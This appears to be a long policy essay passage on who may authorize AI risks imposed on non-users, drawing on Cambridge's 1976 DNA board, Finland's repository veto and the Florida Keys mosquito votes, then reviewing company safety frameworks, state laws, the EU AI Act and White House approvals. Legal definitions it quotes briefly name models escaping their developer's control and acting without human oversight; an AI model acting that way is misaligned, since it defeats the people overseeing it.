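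A. John Simmons, who draws on Locke, distinguishes two questions about a state: whether it does enough good to justify having it, and whether it has a right to rule a particular person. A company may provide an excellent service, but it can't bill people who never ordered it. Similarly, Simmons thinks that even a good state lacks authority over people who have not consented to it, and that nearly everyone is in that position. Murder and theft are still wrong for them, whatever the law says.

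Waldron could reply that people can do without the company's service, while neighbours who share roads and computer networks need common rules whether or not they want them. Philosophers still disagree about whether this need can create authority without consent. But developers gain little if the anarchists are right that it cannot. If a parliament chosen by 340 million people may not expose Ms. Smith to a risk without her consent, it is hard to see why a company she has never dealt with may do so.

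### Conditions for authorizing a risk

Some votes plainly would not help. Shareholders of an AI company could vote unanimously to release a model, and non-users would have no more reason to accept the risk than before. The arguments from equality and good decision-making suggest five conditions:

1. The people who decide include the people exposed.
2. They have adequate information about the risk.
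3. They can refuse it.
4. They can revise the decision later.
5. Basic rights limit what they may approve.

Letting everyone exposed to a risk vote on it prevents one group from giving itself permission to endanger another. But it may be unfair to give everyone an equal vote when some have much more at stake. A town beside a nuclear waste store has more to lose than a distant city, yet the city has more voters. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. Their proposal is difficult to apply to AI misuse because nobody knows whom an attacker will target.

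Estlund's argument implies that voters need information, since those who know nothing about a risk are unlikely to do better than chance. A reasonable standard is that voters or their representatives learn what could go wrong, how likely experts think it is, and where experts disagree. If every voter also had to understand how a model writes exploits, no technical decision would be legitimate.

Authorization includes the power to refuse, unlike consultations such as the European assessments that Asveld describes. But voters who block a model may also prevent software repairs that would have protected them, and they gain little safety if the developer releases the model from another country.

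People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can try again later, when new evidence may show that the majority was wrong. But some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, are irreversible. Voters therefore have reason to demand stronger evidence before such a release than before one that the developer can withdraw.

Rights protect people who would lose every vote. Suppose the invented country could move its entire risk of 3.4 expected deaths a year onto an island of 34,000 people. Each islander's annual risk of death would rise from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, and the other voters would outnumber the islanders almost 10,000 to one. Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority if it denies some citizens their basic liberties or equal standing, because that authority comes from equality. Waldron objects that people disagree about rights as much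 as about anything else, and that judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote. Rights probably can't determine exactly how much risk is acceptable, but they can rule out extreme cases such as the island.

### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Harvard advertised a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a local weekly ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings.

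On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required the two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose its members in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and most of them already had a settled opinion. He chose residents, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a businessman who had once been mayor. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports.

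The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci then tried to extend the ban by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30.

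On February 7 the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a permanent ban and approved the board's rules 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) allowed P3 experiments if researchers used microbes unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and prohibited anything more hazardous. Laboratories had to check their workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses, and a new city committee would oversee them. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

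The residents who decided were well informed and had real power to refuse. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had banned work he could legally do elsewhere. But the council's power ended at the city boundary. In *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Dalton reports Councillor Barbara Ackermann's remark that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Some Harvard biologists did borrow space in other laboratories, and one took experiments to a British military research site, so the work moved near people who had no vote in Cambridge.

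According to Scheffler, the city accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and the mistake went unnoticed until 1980, when the company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. The council voted 8–1 in April 1981 to pass a new ordinance. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the ordinance covered commercial production, required annual inspections and made companies help pay for enforcement.

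The board also paid little attention to bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that the debate ignored it and was almost entirely about accidental release. A patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to another, and a similar limit seems reasonable for public decisions. If citizens approve a technology after considering only accidents, they have not authorized the risk that someone will use it as a weapon.

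### Finland's municipal veto

Finland lets both the local community and the country as a whole refuse a nuclear facility. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company needed a decision in principle from the government declaring that the project was in the overall interest of society. The government could issue it only if the host municipality agreed and nothing suggested that the facility would be unsafe. Parliament then had to ratify the decision.

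In May 1999 Posiva, a company owned by two nuclear operators, applied to bury used nuclear fuel in bedrock at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki in western Finland. *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (Finnish Government, 2000) describes the procedure. Posiva sent every household in Eurajoki and the neighbouring municipalities a report that a ministry had checked, and residents could speak at a public hearing. The ministry also asked the environment ministry, the neighbouring councils and a conservation group for their opinions.

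Eurajoki's council approved the site by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and the government approved it that December. Posiva's *Selecting the Site* gives Parliament's vote in May 2001 as 159–3. Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site* reports that 37 members were absent and one abstained.

The government changed the proposal as well as approving it. Posiva had first applied to bury up to 9,000 tonnes of uranium in used fuel and then reduced this to 6,500. The government allowed about 4,000 tonnes, enough for the existing reactors, because Finland had not yet decided to build more. Posiva had to design the repository so that later generations could retrieve the fuel. The approval would lapse unless the company applied for a construction licence within 15 years, and Posiva would receive no compensation if the government refused one. Hansson's complaint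 that consent offers only a yes or no to a finished plan therefore applies less here.

Posiva received its operating licence in October 2026, for up to 6,500 tonnes of used fuel. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) notes that construction had begun 22 years earlier. Posiva can't bury any fuel until the radiation safety authority, STUK, has inspected the facility, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It must also submit an updated case for long-term safety within ten years.

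This precedent comes closest of the three to meeting all five conditions, although Eurajoki was an unusually willing host. Jalonen (2014) explains that residents were used to the existing nuclear plant, benefited from it and trusted it, and that the repository offered jobs. These are good reasons to agree, but a town that depends on one industry may find it hard to refuse that industry's next request. The neighbouring municipalities, whose residents also lived close to the site, could comment but had no veto.

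Finns have recently argued about when a municipality's approval should be required. Kuntaliitto (2025), the association of Finnish municipalities, welcomed a draft law that required local approval for construction licences, but wanted it required for the decision in principle too. Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026), a record of debate in the Finnish Parliament, includes a similar request from a member. The timing matters because by the time a company applies to build, it has already spent years and a great deal of money on the site, and the council is under more pressure to agree.

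### The Florida Keys votes

In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to test genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 homes in the Florida Keys. The mosquitoes would mate with a local species that spreads Zika and pass on a gene that kills the offspring. Federal regulators approved the trial in August. Many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district held two nonbinding votes, one in Key Haven and one across surrounding Monroe County, as the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes* explains.

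On November 8 Key Haven voted against the trial by 65 to 35 percent, while the rest of the county voted for it by 58 to 42 percent, according to WLRN (2016), a local radio station. Press accounts differ about what the county approved. The Miami Herald reported that both groups answered the same question, about releasing mosquitoes in Key Haven. The Cayman Compass described the county vote as support for a trial somewhere in the county. This matters because accepting a risk near one's own home differs from accepting it for somebody else's neighbourhood.

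The five-member mosquito control board had the final decision. A majority had promised to respect the voters' will, the Cayman Compass reported, but Key Haven and the county as a whole had voted differently. According to KFF Health News, the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's residents had received bad information, and he expected to hold the trial elsewhere in the county. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that the board approved a contract with Oxitec 3–2. In 2021 the company began releasing a newer strain on other islands in the Keys.

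Voters had some control over the board, since three of its five seats were up for election the same day and one member lost after 20 years. But residents of the trial area could not refuse the trial. Goodman may have been right about how well informed they were. Even so, if officials can set aside a refusal because voters misunderstood the risk, they should examine an approval just as critically.

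Neither vote would have been satisfactory on its own. Counting only the county's vote would have let about 40,000 voters place an experiment in a neighbourhood that didn't want it, while counting only Key Haven's would have let a few hundred people prevent a test that might protect the whole county from disease. Finland's law deals with this by requiring both local and national approval, but that makes a refusal more likely. Requiring local approval also works only if the risk has a location, and a model that helps attackers doesn't put the risk in one particular community that could vote on it.

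### Risks to people outside the electorate

Every vote requires a prior decision about who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and voting can't solve it, because people would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. One proposal is to include everyone the decision affects. Robert Goodin argues that this should mean everyone it might affect, which could give the whole world a vote on nearly everything.

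Nozick gives a reason to doubt that everyone affected by a decision should get a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice may matter enormously to all of them, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries. A developer could argue that the people affected by its model don't get a vote on it either. But the rejected men have no right to marry her, while people do have some right not to be put in danger. A better principle might give a say to everyone a decision puts at serious risk.

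An AI model released in a hypothetical country of 340 million people may help attackers anywhere, but its citizens make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. Their vote can't authorize the risk to the other 96 percent. A treaty could give other countries a joint say, although some governments do not answer to their own people and others would refuse to join.

Finland dealt with this problem on a small scale by telling Sweden about the repository under a 1976 Nordic agreement. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate sent comments, and Sweden could object to the project but not veto it. An AI developer's government could likewise warn other countries about a release and answer their objections. This would be fairer than telling them nothing, but it would not amount to authorization.

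People who are not yet born can't vote or send comments. Posiva accepted in its application that the predicted effects on their health should be no greater than those people find acceptable today. This standard at least stops the present generation from protecting itself better than its descendants. Keeping the spent nuclear fuel retrievable also lets later generations change the decision. Both protections could be adapted to AI. A government could refuse to let companies impose a risk on foreigners that it would not allow at home, and could prefer releases that a later government can reverse.

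### The case against prior approval

In a free society, people may normally do whatever the law does not forbid. Nobody had to ask voters before publishing the first web browser, and a committee considering it in 1990 might have imagined the fraud more easily than the benefits. The public also notices the victims of a dangerous product more readily than people who die because a useful one arrived late, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. Requiring approval for every new technology would give officials great power over research, speech, and business.

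Defenders of democratic authorization can accept most of this. A legislature that passes general laws on fraud and dangerous products, and leaves everything else alone, has made a decision that voters can change. A hardware store doesn't need a special vote before selling a hammer, because everyone knows roughly what hammers can do and the law already covers their misuse.

But when no law forbids something, that doesn't always mean lawmakers decided to allow it. In early 1976 no Cambridge law prevented Harvard from building its laboratory, but the council had not weighed the risk and accepted it. The city manager saw no reason for the city to get involved, since nobody had raised a health issue. The case for asking first is therefore strongest when a danger is new, could seriously harm many outsiders, and would be hard to reverse. Publishing the weights of a model that can find and exploit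 flaws without human help meets all three conditions, while selling access to a chatbot that answers gardening questions meets none.

It is also uncertain how much prior approval would slow an industry. Biotechnology executives complained about local rules, yet some of their companies came to prefer them. According to Scheffler, the Genetics Institute, a company founded by a Harvard professor, first tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules, unlike neighbouring Cambridge. About 200 worried residents came to discuss the plan, the city considered a ban, and the company gave up. It opened in Boston instead, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Biogen also preferred Cambridge, partly because the argument there was over and the rules were unlikely to change suddenly.

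Ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules alone don't explain the cluster. Companies wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and the industry also flourished in California, where many firms chose towns with lighter regulation. Still, the example is hard to reconcile with the claim that asking the public first will drive an industry away.

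### Slow and captured regulators

A procedure can satisfy every condition on paper and still work badly because it is too slow. STUK began reviewing Posiva's application for an operating licence in May 2022. The ministry wanted an opinion by the end of 2023, but STUK didn't publish its assessment until August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If new models kept coming out at that rate, a regulator working at STUK's pace would finish reviewing one model after about 20 more had been released.

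Cambridge's council avoided part of this problem by approving classes of experiment instead of voting on each one. It set a limit on the hazard, and a committee checked whether each proposal fell below it. Legislators could similarly decide which capabilities developers may release openly, which they may offer only to approved customers, and which they may not release at all. A regulator would then only need to classify each model, though a disputed test result could still cause delay.

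Deadlines can also speed up a regulator. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the federal guidelines count as approved if the city's health commissioner does not act within 60 days. This keeps the rules current, but a busy or inattentive commissioner may approve a change without considering it. For a dangerous model, it would be safer to treat a missed deadline as a refusal and give the developer a quick appeal.

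Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Cambridge case offers some support for this. When the city manager revived the oversight committee in 1980, he told its members not to obstruct biotechnology, and Biogen helped them revise the rules. The head of the Genetics Institute later recalled that Vellucci promised to attack the company at a public hearing but added in private, "don't worry I want you here."

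A city can cooperate with a company without being captured by it, however. During the discussions with Biogen, residents learned that century-old wooden sewers near its site leaked into people's basements, and the company agreed to sterilize its waste before releasing it. The city's elected councillors also voted in public, and voters could replace them. A company deciding alone is already influenced by its own commercial interests, so the possibility of capture is more a reason to design the regulator carefully than to leave the choice to developers.

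### Authorizing risks that must stay secret

Voters can't judge a danger that is kept secret from them. But if a model finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use, describing it to voters also reveals it to extortionists. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that citizens should at least be able to debate the decision to keep something secret. They could decide openly what officials may withhold, for how long, and who may see it in the meantime.

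The simplest way to inform voters without helping attackers is to publish a summary that leaves out the method. That may be enough for many public decisions, since the residents of Cambridge could set rules for a laboratory without knowing how to run one. But readers have to trust the summary's writer, who may omit something they need, such as how close Mythos 5.2 came to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

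Legislators with security clearance can examine the evidence themselves, and voters can remove them from office. But they may be unable to get advice or explain their decisions. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or lawyers. He also could not tell voters what troubled him. Such a briefing doesn't amount to authorization unless the legislator can also stop the programme.

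A regulator has more time and expertise, and could test a model with the safeguards switched off, question the developer's engineers, and publish a verdict without the dangerous details. Finland's government relied on STUK in this way for technical questions about the repository, and could not license it without STUK's favourable opinion. But voters don't choose a regulator's staff, and secrecy makes it harder to notice when those staff have grown too close to a company.

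These arrangements work better together. Legislators could debate in public how much risk is acceptable and give a regulator the power to refuse any model that exceeds that level. The regulator would judge the secret evidence and publish it once the flaws had been repaired. A committee of legislators with security clearances would check the regulator's work.

The Cambridge board benefited from hearing scientists argue with one another in public. A regulator that meets behind closed doors may hear only from the developer's experts, but it could give independent critics clearance and pay them to argue against a release. Some evidence, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, might never be safe to publish. Voters could then authorize both the people who judge the risk and the limits those people apply, but they could not judge that particular risk themselves.

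## Who decides today what AI risk is acceptable

In the United States, the company that trains a frontier model decides how much risk to non-users is acceptable, under a policy it wrote. State laws require large developers to publish these policies but leave the decision to the developers. Since June 2026 the White House has also held back some models and cleared others, although Congress has passed no law setting out how it should do this. The European Union has gone further by giving its officials the power to withdraw a model from sale.

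### Company safety frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework lists the capabilities a company considers dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets how bad an outcome must be to count, but not what probability of it the company will accept. An internal group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

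The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", one of which covers models that would give attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google makes such a model generally available only after one of its own governance bodies finds the safety case adequate.

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision. They also had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The trust comes closer than any other body at the three companies to representing outsiders, though outsiders do not help choose its members. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that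 if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones might take the lead. Even if that is true, non-users could not rely on the earlier promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would have scored 54 percent.

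The totals call for caution because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. AI risk management is also much younger than aviation safety. But every company scored below 25 percent on defining the level of risk it would tolerate, which matters a great deal for non-users. The frameworks rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that never states its limit still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders have to guess what it is, so they can't easily dispute it.

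Most of the frameworks also leave it unclear who can veto a release, and use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

### Whether setting the limit is a company's job

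Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records, thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply this standard to AI companies and some AI safety organizations. They argue that these groups have taken over a decision that belongs to elected representatives and regulators, and that the groups justify looser limits by citing a race with China.

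Nuclear power shows what a public limit on risk can look like. Starr proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. There was no referendum, but the commissioners answered to Congress and invited public comment, so anyone who thought the number too high could object.

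Companies have reasons to set their own limits on AI misuse, but those reasons don't give them any standing to choose a limit for Ms. Smith. A developer could reply that it has not taken anything over, because legislators had set no limit. A company with a dangerous model has to decide something, and a strict private limit protects people better than none. Misuse is also harder to quantify than a reactor fault. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with failures of military systems, where engineers have more experience to draw on.

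In a November 2025 interview on *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for standards to keep people in control of the future.

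Executives have also asked governments for help. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Executives have been candid in asking for help and admitting that they lack a mandate, and some of this may lead to better rules, but they still approve new models without one.

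### Public consultations by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each that year to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own rules, and changed some of the rules.

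These exercises had real effects, but they covered only how a model should behave and what opinions it should express, such as how it should handle a political question. The companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers, and they did not ask whether they should release a model that could break into a hospital's computers. The Cambridge citizens' board, by contrast, advised a council that could refuse the research.

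A developer could consult the public better by showing a random sample of people its test results, explaining where experts disagree, and asking what yearly chance of a major attack they would accept in return for the model's benefits. Participants would have real influence if the developer promised in advance to follow their answer, but it could still withdraw that promise, as Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

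### Polls, petitions and elections

Polls show little sign that the American public has approved the present arrangement. The Office of Rep. Lieu, which promotes a bill requiring an off switch for AI systems, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. The proposal, as the office describes it, has no drawbacks, so it was easy to support.

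Poll questions are more informative when they state a trade-off. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, a more recent poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

These poll answers make it hard for a developer to claim public support, but bad results have no consequences for its models. The answers also don't amount to a refusal, because someone who wants AI to slow down may still want the model that repairs their hospital's software, and hardly anyone who answers a telephone poll has read a safety report.

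The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give public opinion a formal role. Its signers, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual because it implies that people could reasonably refuse a technology that scientists considered safe. But the statement leaves open who would measure buy-in and how much would be enough. It also does not cover less capable models, even those that are very good at hacking.

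In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had talked about AI, campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A voter who chose a candidate because of electricity prices has expressed no view about how much help a model should be allowed to give an attacker, just as the Cambridge board expressed none about bioterrorism. Unlike a poll, however, the election gave the new members of Congress the authority to decide that by voting on a law.

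### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

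This definition counts non-users fully, because it doesn't depend on whether a victim had accepted anyone's terms. But it omits much of the danger they face. In the invented country, it would cover a single attack that killed 34,000 people but not the scattered hospital attacks, because each of those kills only a few patients, even though together they cause just as many expected deaths. The definition may also exclude an attack in which an extortionist guides a model through a break-in step by step, since a human is overseeing it.

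California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. No official can refuse a release, and the law does not set a maximum level of risk, so a company that published a lax framework and followed it could comply.

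New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act dropped the prohibition and adopted a definition close to California's, including its 50-person threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both states' definitions count only harm from a single incident. Developers must report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

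Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also starts in 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first state requirement of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could reveal that a company broke its own rules. But audits are annual, so a model might already have been on sale for months by then.

Defenders could argue that these laws are a form of authorization. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York considered a similar prohibition and dropped it. So elected officials in both states considered restricting releases and chose disclosure instead, which is more than Cambridge had done before Harvard planned its laboratory.

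This argument has some force, since voters can punish those officials. But the officials decided who would choose the level of risk without setting that level. Finland's approval, by contrast, covered a particular repository and limited the fuel it could hold. California has no comparable limit for GPT-6 Astra, and no agency there had to find the model safe enough before OpenAI released it.

### The European Union

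The EU AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the European market because of the models' reach, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no number of deaths. The only numerical threshold is for computation, and the law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Harm to non-users clearly counts, and harm from a series of small attacks could too.

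Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But even in Europe, each company first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then explains them to the European Commission's AI Office and may proceed only if the model meets them.

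Under the EU's AI Act, developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can overrule them afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Parliament approved the law in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and can amend it if the Commission proposes a change. Of the arrangements now in force, this one has the best claim to be democratic authorization.

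If the Commission removed a model from the European market, a hospital in Lyon could no longer buy it, but an extortionist outside Europe could still use it to attack that hospital. The power to remove a model therefore works best on a company that would rather fix its model everywhere than lose its European customers.

### The White House's informal approvals

In spring 2026 the American government considered licensing AI models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested treating them as the Food and Drug Administration treats new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and others in the White House resisted. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 is much milder (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Agencies must build a classified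 test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to be "covered". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, Lawfare reports. One clause bars the use of this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

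Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes the president, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

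If the critics are right, an elected president's administration can now refuse a model, which no state can do. The administration also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, "no private company can replicate". Part of the order would help the people most likely to lose from a release by telling officials to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

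But the public can't see what the government has accepted on its behalf. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, but keeping the rules secret prevents the kind of debate that Dennis Thompson thought could justify secrecy about the details. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly in biology might not be covered. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a patient who thought officials had cleared a model carelessly could not use the order to challenge them.

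The government's AI testers may have lost some independence. Staff of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour one company's model over a rival's, or give one political party early access. The Center does not show that either has happened, but voters would have trouble finding out under a secret framework.

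In September the president and six companies agreed on further commitments, which rely on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation. The companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company could ignore its auditors without breaking the law.

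### Bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues report that three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block the release of dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
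| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before a release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Its text at that time, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), used California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. An earlier federal draft did not require the harm to occur in a single incident, so it could have covered the scattered hospital attacks.

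Supporters liked the bill's flexibility. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law and that competing private verifiers would cope better than fixed rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) had already made a fuller case for this approach. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A legislature could legitimately set up such a system. But certifiers can't refuse a model on behalf of non-users if its developer can decline to join. Verifiers that compete for customers also have a reason to be lenient unless the government watches them closely.

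Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the July bill because it let the developer decide whether to release a seriously threatening model. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, pointed to a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a power to suspend a model is different from a requirement to approve it before release. Suspension comes too late if the model's weights are already public. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the original bill's Republican co-leader, has not formally joined it.

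The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the administration already does. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for vetting of this kind, either by the federal testing centre or by licensed private auditors. Putting the vetting into statute would be an improvement even if officials made the same decisions, because Congress would have debated the rules in public and could change them. But the administration's secretive practice in 2026 has strengthened the worry that licensing gives officials too much power over the industry.

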